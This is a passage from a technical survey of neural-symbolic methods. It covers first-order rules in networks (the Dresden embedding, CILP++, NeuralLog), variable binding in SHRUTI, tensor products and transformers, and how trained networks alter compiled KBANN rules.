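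    pantry(X) ← adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y), adjoins(X, Z), dining_room(Z)

Rumelhart's network had no input for *adjoins*. McCarthy thought that recognising pantries might take an entirely different network that could reuse nothing from the old one. The old network lacked what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability to extend a representation to cover something new. His other example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English by adjusting 20,000 weights. A person who learns that Q stands for "ch" in Chinese names can use it immediately when reading aloud, and McCarthy asked how a network could do the same. For a network that identifies every room in a house, he thought it might be enough if someone could specify its inputs and outputs.

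### Copying a rule for every object

For a single house, we can answer McCarthy by replacing the rule with all its instances. Each statement such as *adjoins(room3, room7)* gets an input unit, and each instance of the rule gets a hidden unit. The pantry rule has three variables, so it has 1,000 instances in a house with ten rooms and a million in a building with a hundred rooms. Gunn and Windridge, in *Revisiting direct neuralisation of first-order logic*, point out that a first-order language with finitely many symbols is equivalent to propositional logic, so replacing the rule with its instances loses no logical content. For the same reason, Hitzler and colleagues still classify networks such as SHRUTI as propositional, since they have relations but a fixed set of objects.

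The copies require many units, however. Gunn and Windridge consider the rule that an object is in only one place at a time. With ten objects, ten places and ten moments, the network has 1,000 input units. For each object and moment, a direct translation adds a hidden unit for every pair of places. They estimate that this takes roughly 10,000 hidden units, although 4,500 are enough if each pair is counted once. A better translation needs only 100 hidden units, one for each combination of object and moment. Each fires if more than one of its ten inputs is on.

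Copying also makes learning harder, because a single rule about all rooms becomes a thousand unconnected rules, each supported by very few examples. Gunn and Windridge suggest sharing weights across the copies, as convolutional networks do across different parts of an image.

Copying fails altogether when there are infinitely many objects, and the Dresden group concentrated on that case.

### Writing a set of facts as one number

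The Dresden solution represents a whole set of facts, even an infinite one, by a single real number, which one input unit can hold. The standard example is the program for even and odd numbers, where s(X) is the number after X:

    even(0)
    even(s(X)) ← odd(X)
    odd(X) ← not even(X)

The first step is to number all the ground atoms, which are statements without variables, such as *even(3)*, using a level mapping. Bader and colleagues give *even(n)* the level 2n + 1 and *odd(n)* the level 2n + 2, which gives the order *even(0)*, *odd(0)*, *even(1)*, *odd(1)* and so on. No two atoms share a level, and the numbering shows that the program is acyclic.

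The second step turns a set of atoms I into a number:

    number for I = Σ b^(−level of A), summed over all atoms A in I

The k-th digit after the point of this number in base b is 1 if the atom at level k is true, and 0 otherwise. Base 2 would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number in base 2 but would stand for different sets. Any larger base avoids this problem.

With b = 4, the set {even(0), odd(1)} becomes 1/4 + 1/4^4. The program's intended model contains even(0), odd(1), even(2), odd(3) and so on, whose levels are 1, 4, 5, 8, …. Its number is 1/4 + 1/4^4 + 1/4^5 + 1/4^8 + …, which is exactly 13/51, or about 0.2549.

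The immediate-consequence operator T_P now becomes a function from numbers to numbers. For this program, it shifts all the digits one place to the right, inverts those that move from an "even" place to an "odd" place, and puts a 1 in front for the fact *even(0)*. Starting from the empty set, it gives:

| Pass | First six base-4 digits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.110101 | 0.31667 |
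| 2 | 0.101111 | 0.27083 |
| 3 | 0.100010 | 0.25104 |
| 4 | 0.100100 | 0.25391 |
| 5 | 0.100111 | 0.25514 |
| 6 | 0.100110 | 0.25496 |
| Limit | 0.100110 | 0.25490 |

Each pass makes one more digit permanently correct.

The third step is to show that T_P always brings numbers closer together in this way. Suppose two sets first differ at level n. All the later digits together can contribute at most b^−n/(b − 1), so the two numbers differ by at least

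    b^−n − b^−n/(b − 1) = b^−n × (b − 2)/(b − 1)

After one application of T_P, the sets agree up to and including level n, because conclusions at that level depend only on lower levels. Their numbers then differ by at most b^−n/(b − 1), so the distance has shrunk by a factor of at least b − 2, which exceeds 1 when b > 3. With b = 4, each application at least halves the distance. The function is therefore a continuous contraction, and Banach's theorem applies as it did to acyclic propositional programs.

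The last step uses a theorem that Ken-Ichi Funahashi published in 1989. A network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers to any desired accuracy. The numbers that represent sets of atoms form such a set, so for any ε > 0, some three-layer network computes T_P with an error of at most ε. If the network's output feeds back into its input and b = 4, each pass halves the existing error and adds at most ε, so the total stays below about 2ε.

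### The limits of a single number

Funahashi's theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't give the weights or the number of units. Bader and colleagues therefore worked out how to construct one. The first n digits of the output depend only on the first n − 1 digits of the input, so the function can be treated as constant on each of 2^(n−1) short intervals. Each step from one interval to the next requires one sigmoid hidden unit, so the number of hidden units grows from three for three digits to more than 33 million for 26 digits.

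Double-precision arithmetic also limits the method to about 26 levels, because each level takes two bits when b = 4 and a double-precision number has 53 significant bits. For the example program, 26 levels cover only the numbers from 0 to 12.

Bader and colleagues eased the precision problem by spreading a set of atoms over several numbers. With two numbers, the first can hold the "even" atoms and the second the "odd" atoms, so the intended model becomes the point (4/15, 1/15). This doubles the number of atoms that fit, and using more numbers increases it further.

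But the construction still needs a hidden unit for every combination of truth values of the atoms it covers, so ten atoms need 1,024 units and twenty need about a million. Copying the rules for each number from 0 to 12 and compiling the copies as ordinary propositional rules takes only 26 hidden units, one per rule instance. The embedding can represent an infinite set of facts, but in a network of realistic size it covers fewer atoms than copying does.

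The requirement that every atom have its own level also excludes many ordinary rules. In the pantry rule, Y and Z occur in the conditions but not in the conclusion. With infinitely many rooms, *pantry(room1)* would depend on infinitely many statements, which cannot all have lower levels because only finitely many whole numbers lie below any whole number. Bader and colleagues therefore accept only "covered" programs, which have no such variables. Their method can reason about infinitely many numbers, but it can handle McCarthy's pantry only in a finite building, where copying the rule would also work.

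### Training the first-order network

The Dresden group's trainable version, FineBlend, appeared in 2007. Bader, Hitzler and colleagues tested it on the even and odd program in *A Fully Connectionist Model Generator for Covered First-Order Logic Programs*. Each hidden unit is responsible for a region of the input space and stores an output for it. Only the unit responsible for the current input fires. Training moves its stored output towards the correct one, adds units where errors accumulate and removes units that contribute little.

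They first compiled a wrong program, with the rules even(s(X)) ← not odd(X) and odd(X) ← even(X). They then trained the network on random sets of atoms, each paired with what the correct program derives from that set in one step. With lenient criteria for removing units, the error fell while the number of units grew, whereas with strict criteria the network shrank but the error rose. A general-purpose growing network, supervised growing neural gas, soon stopped improving on the same task, although they had tried only some of its settings. In another test, they removed a third of FineBlend's hidden units after 5,000 examples. The error rose only slightly above the tolerance and soon fell again as training continued.

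The team also tested whether a trained network could reason. They trained one from scratch, connected its outputs to its inputs and started it from five random points. Each time, it settled close to the intended model within six passes.

Bader and colleagues concluded that the propositional fixation can be overcome. Their evidence is one program with three rules, which the network learned from examples generated by the correct program. The network also learns separately for each region of the input space, so nothing in it connects the instances of a general rule, such as the rule that the successor of any odd number is even. They did not extract rules from the trained network and thought that extracting first-order rules would require "entirely new ideas".

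### Turning relations into features

França and colleagues took a more practical approach with CILP++, which converts relational examples into ordinary features before training. Their illustration is a small family. The known facts are mother(mom1, daughter1), wife(daughter1, husband1) and wife(daughter2, husband2), and the network should learn the relation "mother-in-law". The positive example is motherInLaw(mom1, husband1). CILP++ looks up facts about the people in the example, then facts about anyone those facts mention, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. It then replaces the names with variables. The result is the example's bottom clause, the most specific rule that could explain it:

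    motherInLaw(A, B) ← mother(A, C), wife(C, B)

The negative example, in which daughter1 is not the mother-in-law of husband2, gives only the condition wife(A, C). Each distinct condition becomes an input unit. With the inputs in the order mother(A, C), wife(C, B), wife(A, C), the positive example is (1, 1, 0) and the negative one is (0, 0, 1). A CILP network can train on these vectors directly.

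CILP++ builds its hidden units from the bottom clauses of a small sample of positive examples. Each compiled rule is therefore an elaborated example, and an expert's rules affect the network only through the facts they help to derive. França and colleagues compared CILP++ with a network that had only two hidden units and no compiled rules, and with Aleph, an inductive logic programming system that searches for rules directly. The tasks were to recognise chemicals that cause mutations (Mutagenesis), judge chess positions (KRK), work out who advises whom in a university department (UW-CSE), and compare possible Alzheimer's drugs on four properties. The table gives accuracy in percent and total run time in hours and minutes.

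| Dataset | Aleph | CILP++ with compiled examples | CILP++ with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.9 (0:08) | 91.7 (0:11) | 89.2 (0:10) |
| KRK | 99.6 (0:11) | 98.3 (0:05) | 98.4 (0:05) |
| UW-CSE | 84.9 (0:46) | 66.2 (0:09) | 70.0 (0:09) |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 78.7 (1:31) | 79.0 (1:24) | 77.1 (1:14) |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 69.5 (8:06) | 63.6 (4:20) | 63.3 (2:48) |
| Alzheimer's, memory | 68.6 (3:48) | 60.4 (1:42) | 59.8 (1:19) |
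| Alzheimer's, toxicity | 80.5 (6:02) | 79.9 (3:05) | 81.7 (2:12) |

CILP++ with compiled examples took about half as long as Aleph overall, 11 hours against 20.5. It was clearly more accurate than Aleph on Mutagenesis, about equal on two of the Alzheimer's tasks and clearly worse on the other two. On UW-CSE it was no better than always answering "no", which would score 66.7 percent because two thirds of the examples are negative. Aleph used three rounds of facts there, but França and colleagues had to limit the bottom clauses for CILP++ to one because more rounds made them too large. They acknowledge that this lost a lot of information.

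Compiling the examples made no overall difference. Averaged over the seven datasets, CILP++ scored 77.0 percent with compiled examples and 77.1 percent with two hidden units and nothing compiled. The neural network was not essential either, since C4.5, the decision-tree program, reached 98.8 percent on KRK and 85.4 percent on Mutagenesis with the same kind of features, in about two minutes each. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the features. França found CILP++ less robust than Aleph to wrongly labelled examples, although Aleph's accuracy fell faster as the noise increased.

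This approach can handle the pantry, because *adjoins* and *kitchen* would appear in the bottom clauses. But a logic program handles the relations between objects before training starts, and the network remains propositional. It treats mother(A, C) and wife(C, B) as two unrelated inputs and does not represent the fact that both contain the same C. Suppose another woman has two daughters and the second is B's wife. If the variables get their letters in order of appearance, her example contains mother(A, C), mother(A, D) and wife(D, B), and the input for wife(C, B) stays off. The network would have to learn this case separately, although the rule is the same.

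### Rules as templates

Later systems keep the rule as a template and apply it to all objects at once. *NeuralLog* (Guimarães and Santos Costa, 2021) stores each two-place relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every object, and each property as a list with one entry per object. Multiplying the list of kitchens by the *adjoins* matrix gives a positive number for every room next to a kitchen. Doing the same for dining rooms and multiplying the two results entry by entry leaves only the rooms next to both, which are the pantries under the rule. If two rules have the same conclusion, the system adds their results. Every operation is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights of chosen facts.

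NeuralLog comes closest of the methods in this section to what McCarthy asked for. Its inputs and outputs are clear, the same rule works for every room, and a new rule adds a layer without making the rest of the network useless. This flexibility comes from the logic program from which NeuralLog builds the network, so a new rule must still be written as a line of code.

NeuralLog also supports only part of first-order logic. Facts can relate at most two objects, there is no negation or successor function, and recursive rules run only to a fixed depth. It therefore cannot express the even and odd program, which the Dresden network was designed for. Guimarães and Santos Costa add that the network's results may not match the logic exactly. For example, a room next to two kitchens gets a value of 2, whereas the result in logic would be only "true".

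The user must also supply the rules. *Meta-Interpretive Learning meets Neural Networks* (Guimarães and Santos Costa, 2021) avoids this by generating them from three patterns, each of which concludes that a relation holds from X to Y. The first requires a known relation from X to Y, and the second requires one from Y to X. The third requires a known relation from X to another object Z and a known relation, possibly the same one, from Z to Y.

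Their program fills the patterns with every known relation, gives each resulting rule a weight and relies on training to find the useful ones. With 45 relations, the patterns produce 2,115 rules, nearly all from the third pattern, so longer patterns would quickly produce too many rules to manage.

They compared the system with Neural-LP, which also learns weighted rules, on predicting missing relations. On UW-CSE, the correct answer was among the system's top ten for 92 percent of queries, against 44 percent for Neural-LP. However, Neural-LP scored slightly higher on a measure that gives most credit for ranking the correct answer first. Neural-LP also did better on WordNet, a database of relations between words, where its top ten included the correct answer for 94 percent of queries, against 82 percent for the system.

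NeuralLog identifies each object by its row number, and the matrix product matches the two occurrences of Z in the third pattern. No unit represents a variable that could refer to different objects at different times. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* lists the nature of a "first-order neuron" as an open question and links it to variable binding.

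## Keeping track of which object fills which role

NeuralLog can apply one rule to every object because each object has a permanent row in its matrices. Following a story takes something more flexible, since any new fact can put any object in any role for a moment. Take the rule that if X gives Z to Y, then Y owns Z:

    own(Y, Z) ← give(X, Y, Z)

A network that is told that John gave Mary a book should conclude that Mary owns it. Turning on the units for *give*, *John*, *Mary* and *book* is not enough, because the same four units would be on if Mary had given the book to John. Representing two facts at once adds to the ambiguity. In *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) point out that the units active for "John gave Mary Book1" and "Susan bought Car7" together could also stand for "Susan gave John Car7". The binding problem is how to record which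 object fills which role for as long as it matters.

A separate unit for every possible fact would avoid the confusion but require too many units. Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimate that common sense involves hundreds of thousands of concepts. Even 100,000 objects allow 10^15 different facts about who gives what to whom, as many as the connections they count in the human brain. Around 1990, they proposed encoding bindings in the timing of signals, and Paul Smolensky proposed encoding them in products of vectors.

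### SHRUTI

The timing model is called SHRUTI in its published version, *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993). It is meant to explain reasoning that people do without noticing. For example, when readers of Little Red Riding Hood learn that the wolf heard woodcutters nearby and decided to wait, they understand why at once, although spelling out the reason takes a long chain of inferences.

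SHRUTI has one unit for each object and one for each role of each relation. Active units fire in a repeating cycle of about 10 milliseconds. Each pulse lasts about 1 millisecond, so the cycle has room for ten time slots, or phases. A role unit that fires in the same slot as an object is bound to that object. The example works as follows:

1. John, Mary and the book each get a slot of their own.
2. The units for *giver*, *recipient* and *gift* fire in the slots of John, Mary and the book.
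3. The rule consists of two links, from *recipient* to *owner* and from *gift* to *possession*. No link leaves *giver*, because X does not occur in the conclusion.
4. A role unit that receives a pulse fires in the same slot of the next cycle.

The table adds a second rule, can_sell(Y, Z) ← own(Y, Z), whose roles are *seller* and *goods*.

| Slot | At the start | After one cycle | After two cycles |
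|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, giver | John, giver | John, giver |
| 2 | Mary, recipient | Mary, recipient, owner | Mary, recipient, owner, seller |
| 3 | book, gift | book, gift, possession | book, gift, possession, goods |

Within 20 milliseconds, the network infers that Mary owns the book and can sell it. It needs no link between *Mary* and *owner*, and the same four links would work for any people and any gift.

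The network can also work backwards from a question. To ask whether Mary can sell the book, one makes *seller* fire in time with Mary and *goods* in time with the book. Links in the opposite direction then pass these time slots to the roles of *own*, and then to the roles of *give* and *buy*. Each stored fact has its own unit, which fires only if it receives an uninterrupted signal for a whole cycle. An active role interrupts the signal unless the object that fills that role in the fact fires at the same moment. The unit for the fact that John gave Mary the book fires, because *recipient* fires with Mary, *gift* fires with the book, and *giver* is inactive and so doesn't interrupt the signal. This sends a "yes" signal back to *can_sell*. The unit for the fact that John bought Car7 doesn't fire, because *buyer* fires with Mary instead of John and interrupts the signal.

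Each rule in a chain takes one 10-millisecond cycle, so a chain of ten rules takes about a tenth of a second. The size of the rule base does not affect this time, because all applicable rules work in parallel. The number of units grows only in proportion to the number of rules, facts, roles and objects. Shastri and Ajjanagadde chose the cycle length as biologically plausible. They cite recordings from the visual cortex of cats, in which cells responding to a moving bar of light fired in synchrony, but they do not claim that the brain stores rules in this way.

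### What SHRUTI cannot do

Ten slots would allow ten objects, but small timing errors add up, so Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the practical limit at about seven. With seven objects, the gap between neighbouring pulses is about 0.4 of a pulse width, and each pulse can drift by half of that before two objects can be confused. If every link adds an error of up to 0.05 of a pulse width, only four rules in a row are safe in the worst case, compared with ten for five objects. The limit applies to objects, not bindings, since Mary needs only one slot however many roles she fills. Trent Lange and Michael Dyer, whose own system gave each object a permanent numerical signature, argued that SHRUTI would run out of slots. In *Temporal synchrony, dynamic bindings, and Shruti*, Shastri replied that the limit is high enough and that the slots act as temporary signatures.

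The first version could hold only one active fact per relation, so it could not represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Tom" at the same time and infer that John may be jealous of Tom. *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem Using Temporal Synchrony* (Mani and Shastri, 1992) gave each relation about three sets of role units and a switch that assigns each new fact to a free set. This also allowed limited recursive reasoning, and it increased the network's size and running time only by a constant factor.

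Some rules cannot be used to reason backwards from a question. If a variable occurs twice in the conditions, it must also occur in the conclusion, and the question must specify its value. McCarthy's pantry rule breaks this requirement, because the variable for the neighbouring kitchen occurs twice in the conditions but not in the conclusion. Asking whether room 1 is a pantry assigns a slot to room 1 but not to the kitchen, so the network cannot check that the room next to room 1 is the same room as the kitchen. A network that reasons forwards from facts can make this check with a unit that fires only if two roles share a slot. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's restriction also rules out general transitivity, as in "if X is part of Y and Y is part of Z, then X is part of Z". They suggest that people handle such cases with dedicated links for a few familiar relations.

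SHRUTI's designers wrote its rules by hand. *Acquisition of concepts and causal rules in SHRUTI* (Wendelken and Shastri, 2003) showed how SHRUTI could learn some of them from experience. A link from event A to event B grows stronger when B follows soon after A and weaker when it does not, until its weight equals the share of cases in which B followed.

Wendelken and Shastri also had a simulated football player learn a new concept. The player had to get the ball, approach the goal and shoot, but getting the ball took the player away from the goal, and the original network could not find the correct first action. After simulating the three actions in the right order, the network had strengthened a spare group of units that stood for approaching the goal with the ball, which gave it a path to that action. The spare groups already had weak links in the right pattern, because, they say, circuits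 this complex could not be expected to emerge from a random network. Learning therefore selected from partly prepared circuits, and the ability to bind was present from the start.

### Tensor products

Most networks around 1990 gave each role its own group of units. NETtalk, for example, had one group of input units for each of seven neighbouring letters. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) objected that this confines each role to one group of units, when much of the power of networks comes from patterns spread over many units. He represented the roles as such patterns too.

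In his scheme, every role and every filler is a vector. The binding of a filler f to a role r is their outer product, f ⊗ r, a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. A fact is the sum of its bindings. To find what fills a role, one multiplies the summed table by the role's vector.

Suppose *owner* is (0.6, 0.8), *possession* is (0.8, −0.6), *Mary* is (1, 2) and *book* is (3, 1). "Mary owns the book" is then the sum of two tables:

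    Mary ⊗ owner     book ⊗ possession     sum
    0.6   0.8        2.4  −1.8             3.0  −1.0
    1.2   1.6        0.8  −0.6             2.0   1.0

Multiplying the sum by *owner* gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1 for the first row and 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2 for the second. The result, (1, 2), is the vector for Mary. Multiplying by *possession* gives (3, 1), the vector for the book. If the book owned Mary, the rows of the sum would instead be (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

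The recovery works because multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector s gives f times the dot product r · s. Here each role vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the unwanted filler disappears. A rule can use the same property. If the roles of *give* are also orthogonal and of length 1, this matrix turns any fact about giving into the corresponding fact about owning:

    recipient ⊗ owner + gift ⊗ possession

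Multiplying the table for "John gave Mary the book" by the matrix on the right moves Mary from *recipient* to *owner* and the book from *gift* to *possession*, and drops John. The same matrix works for all objects, as SHRUTI's two links do.

If the role vectors are not orthogonal, the fillers mix. Suppose *owner* is (1, 0) and *possession* is (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. Asking for the owner then gives Mary plus 0.6 of the book, or (2.8, 2.6), which points almost as much towards the book as towards Mary. An exact answer is still possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here, multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead of *owner* cancels the book and gives (1, 2) again. With three roles in two dimensions, no such vectors exist in general. Penn, in *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*,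 matches the two conditions to two ways of learning. Orthogonal vectors of length 1 suit Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between units that are active together. Vectors that are linearly independent but not orthogonal need the Widrow–Hoff rule, which corrects the links according to the remaining error.

Smolensky's scheme has a problem similar to SHRUTI's false facts. Adding "John loves Mary" to "Tom loves Sue" produces the same table as adding "John loves Sue" to "Tom loves Mary", whatever vectors are used. Smolensky notes the same problem for two-letter strings. One remedy is to bind each whole fact to another vector that labels it, but this makes the table three-dimensional.

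The tables for nested facts, such as "Ann knows that Mary owns the book", grow in the same way because the filler is itself a table. With 100 numbers per vector, a simple binding needs 10,000 numbers, one level of nesting needs a million, and two levels need 100 million.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, avoid this growth. They sum the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, so binding two vectors of length n gives another vector of length n. This operation is called circular convolution. In the example, the diagonals of Mary ⊗ owner sum to 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, so the binding is (2.2, 2.0).

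Recovery, however, becomes approximate. The usual decoding step, circular correlation with *owner*, gives (2.92, 2.96), a poor match for (1, 2). The method needs long random vectors, so that the errors largely average out, and a list of all known fillers to compare the result with. For vectors with 1,000 numbers and a fact with three bindings, the correct filler scores about 1 in this comparison, while the others usually score within about 0.1 of zero.

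### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks are the wrong kind of theory of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. On the classical view, this is because the two thoughts consist of the same symbols arranged differently. A network of associations has no such parts, so one could train it to understand one sentence and not the other. If its designer builds in symbols and rules, they argued, the network is only a new way to run a classical system and explains nothing further about thought.

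Smolensky began his work on tensor products as a response. When Mary fills different roles in two sentences, the vector for Mary stays the same and only the role vector differs, so a network can have structured representations without a separate place for each symbol. He also rejected using networks merely to run symbolic programs, which would make AI systems faster and more tolerant of hardware faults but "just as brittle". In his view, a network should process the whole pattern at once and weigh many soft constraints, so that symbolic rules describe its behaviour only approximately. Tensor products by themselves do not show that such processing works better.

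Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that Mary's vector is not actually present in the sum and so cannot cause anything. None of the numbers 3, −1, 2 and 1 in the example belongs to Mary alone, but the rule matrix acts on the whole table and gives the right result for every filler. The structure therefore does affect what the network computes.

Their other point, that nothing forces a network to use the same vector for Mary in both roles, is harder to answer. A tensor-product network is systematic only if someone designs or trains it to be. The same is true of symbolic programs, since a programmer can write one that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Experiments are needed to determine whether networks become systematic through training.

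### Binding in trained transformers

Nobody builds roles or bindings into transformers, the networks behind today's language models, so researchers can use them to test whether a network learns to track roles without being designed to. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each. Its layers update these vectors repeatedly, and a mechanism called attention carries information from one token's position to another. Researchers can alter a vector inside the network and see how the answer changes.

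Using such experiments, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2024 that models attach a shared tag, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that they found these IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model and could transplant them from one task to another.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a direct test of this account. A prompt lists two pairs, each an entity and its attribute, and then asks about one of the entities. The experimenters estimate each pair's ID by averaging the vectors at the question's position over many prompts that ask about that pair. They then subtract one ID and add the other. If the account is right, the model should switch to the other entity's attribute. The experimenters estimate the IDs from half of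 the entities and test them on the other half, so an ID that worked only for particular names would fail.

The tags seem to record order more than meaning. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common finding and gives an example in which box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. To give the colour of the fruit in box B, a language model uses B's position as the second box to find the second fruit, and then answers "yellow". This order information forms in the middle layers, at the tokens for the boxes and fruits, and later moves to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

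*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that order becomes a noisy guide for pairs in the middle of longer lists, and that language models supplement this positional mechanism with a lexical and a reflexive one. Suppose a text mentions that Ann loves pie, and the question is who loves pie. The positional mechanism selects the person in the same place in the list as "pie", the lexical mechanism selects whoever is paired with the word "pie", and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to "Ann". A simple model that combines all three matched the language models' predictions with 95 percent agreement. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the entity named in the question, but only in layers 11 to 16. Accuracy fell from 98 to 37 percent, so most of the answers depended on information that moves in those layers.

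Binding IDs resemble SHRUTI's time slots. Shastri and Ajjanagadde observed that a slot does the same job as a temporary marker passed from unit to unit, and a binding ID is such a marker in the form of a vector. Neither the slot nor the binding ID depends on which object it marks. But SHRUTI also draws conclusions, because its links pass the marker on to new roles. The experiments with lists test only whether a model can look up a pair stated in the text.

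The lookup itself is close to Smolensky's recovery step. In attention, each earlier token offers a key and a value, and the current token sends out a query. In its simplest form, attention computes

    output = Σ value × (key · query)

which is the same as multiplying a sum of outer products by a role vector, with the keys as roles and the values as fillers. Standard transformers differ in two ways that reduce mixing. They exaggerate the differences between the dot products, so that scores of 10 and 6, for example, become weights of 0.98 and 0.02. They also store every key and value separately instead of adding them into one table, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

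Unlike SHRUTI, a transformer can learn to bind variables without built-in circuits for doing so. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* describes a transformer trained on short programs such as a = 3, b = a, c = b. Finding a variable's value takes up to four steps, and the programs include other chains of assignments as distractions. The network first guessed numbers at random, then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and only later learned to follow the chains. The shortcut is right whenever the answer comes early, so a network can answer many questions correctly before it has learned to bind variables.

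## What training does to the inserted rules

A transformer can learn to bind variables without a built-in mechanism. For compiled networks, the question is how much of the designer's built-in structure remains after training. Shavlik warned that hidden units might not keep their original meanings. In KBANN's promoter network, for example, the unit compiled to detect the minus-35 region might end up detecting something else.

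### Do units keep their meanings?

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assumed that training does not significantly alter what units mean. They needed this assumption to label extracted rules with names from the original theory. After examining trained networks, they reported that the meanings "usually are quite stable", but gave no measurements. They also cited Richard Sutton's contrary argument from 1986 that gradient descent is most likely to change the units that have been most useful so far.

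When the theory is incomplete, training tends to change the compiled units before it uses spare ones. KBANN's design seems to make this problem more likely, because a hidden unit's error signal is proportional to the weight of its outgoing link. If a compiled unit and a spare unit have the same activation, and their outgoing weights are 4 and 0.1, the compiled unit receives a signal 40 times as strong.

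In the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from a trained promoter network, only one of the minus-35 unit's four original rules, TTG*CA (where * is any letter), was unchanged. The rule for CTTGAC originally required all six letters, but after training any three of five of them were enough. The other two rules became weighted sums. In one, two matches among a T, a G and an A at particular positions were usually enough. In the other, a T had largely replaced the final C.

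All four rules still used only letters between positions −37 and −30, although training could have brought in letters from any of the 57 positions. The unit therefore still represented the minus-35 region, but its test had become much looser. The weights may have changed more than these rules show, because the extraction method leaves out groups of links that have little effect.

The network learned to ignore the conformation rules, however, and the extracted rule for promoters includes only the minus-10 and minus-35 regions. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the letters outside those two regions matter less than biologists had thought.

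The same paper lists large shifts in meaning as a limitation of the method. These shifts often occur when the theory lacks a term that the task requires, because training then modifies existing units to fill the gap. In their 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik add that this can force correct rules to change, which may reduce accuracy on new examples. The stability they saw in their networks may therefore depend on the theory having enough intermediate concepts.

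They also describe a system by B. F. Katz (1989) that quickly stopped resembling its rules. To make classification faster, the system built new links that bypassed intermediate stages, and its corrections could then no longer be read as rules. KBANN prevents such shortcuts by adding links only between neighbouring levels.

### Holding the weights in place

One way to protect the rules is to add a penalty to the error for every weight that leaves its starting value. Towell and Shavlik experimented with this one:

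    penalty = λ Σ (ω − ω_init)² / (1 + (ω − ω_init)²)

Here ω is a weight's current value, ω_init is its starting value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to the squared distance for small changes and levels off at λ per weight for large ones. The table compares this penalty with a plain squared penalty for λ = 1.

| Change | Penalty above | Plain squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
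| One weight moves from 4 to 0 | 0.94 | 16 |
| One weight moves from −4 to 4 | 0.98 | 64 |
| Ten weights each move by 0.4 | 1.38 | 1.6 |

The plain squared penalty is much smaller for many small weight shifts than for removing one condition. Towell and Shavlik's penalty instead favors removing the condition, a change that a reader can understand more easily. Their penalty also does little to reverse a correction once training has made it. Its pull on a weight is strongest about 0.58 from the starting value and falls to about 4 percent of that maximum at a distance of 4.

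Towell and Shavlik did not use the penalty in the experiments in their 1994 paper, and say only that it had proved beneficial in other work. The penalty also protects only the weights, and a unit's meaning can change even if its weights stay the same, because the units that feed it may change.

Freezing a unit, as KBANN does for "definitional" rules, gives a firmer guarantee that the unit will keep its meaning. If a frozen unit receives only the network's inputs, its meaning cannot change. But training cannot correct it either, so freezing suits rules that are true by definition, such as Towell and Shavlik's example of a rule defining a "blot" in backgammon (a piece standing alone on a point).

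In their 1993 experiments, Towell and Shavlik used weight decay, which Geoffrey Hinton had recommended for making networks easier to interpret. They multiplied every weight by 0.99999 after each example. Decay removes weak links that training does not need, but because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, it also weakens any compiled condition that the examples do not reinforce. Over the maximum of 500 passes through 900 splice-junction examples, decay alone would shrink a weight of 4 to 0.04. With 95 promoter examples, it would shrink the same weight to about 2.5. Training ended sooner if the network had learned its examples, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

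### Adding units for missing rules

These protections do not help when the theory lacks a whole rule. Opitz and Shavlik developed two systems, TopGen and REGENT, that add units to the network for the missing rules.

TopGen first trains the KBANN network. It then uses the training examples to count two kinds of error for each unit: staying off when it should be on, and coming on when it should be off. Where errors are frequent, it adds a new unit with links to all the inputs. How it attaches the new unit depends on the error and on whether the existing unit computes an "and" or an "or":

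| Error | Existing "or" unit | Existing "and" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Off when it should be on | Add the new unit as another alternative | Create an "or" of the old unit and the new one |
| On when it should be off | Create an "and" of the old unit and the new one | Add the new unit as another condition |

In Opitz and Shavlik's example of a theory that lacks the rule b ← not d, e, g, TopGen could add a new unit as a third way to activate the unit for b. Training could then turn the new unit into the missing rule, and the units for the two known rules would not have to compensate for its absence.

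TopGen trains each enlarged network, keeps a queue of candidates and always expands the best one. It stopped improving after 10 to 30 networks. Opitz and Shavlik attribute this mostly to every candidate containing the whole original network. REGENT searches more widely with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 variants of the KBANN network, some with added units and others with deleted units. It then creates new networks by mutation, which uses TopGen's method, and by crossover, which combines parts of two networks.

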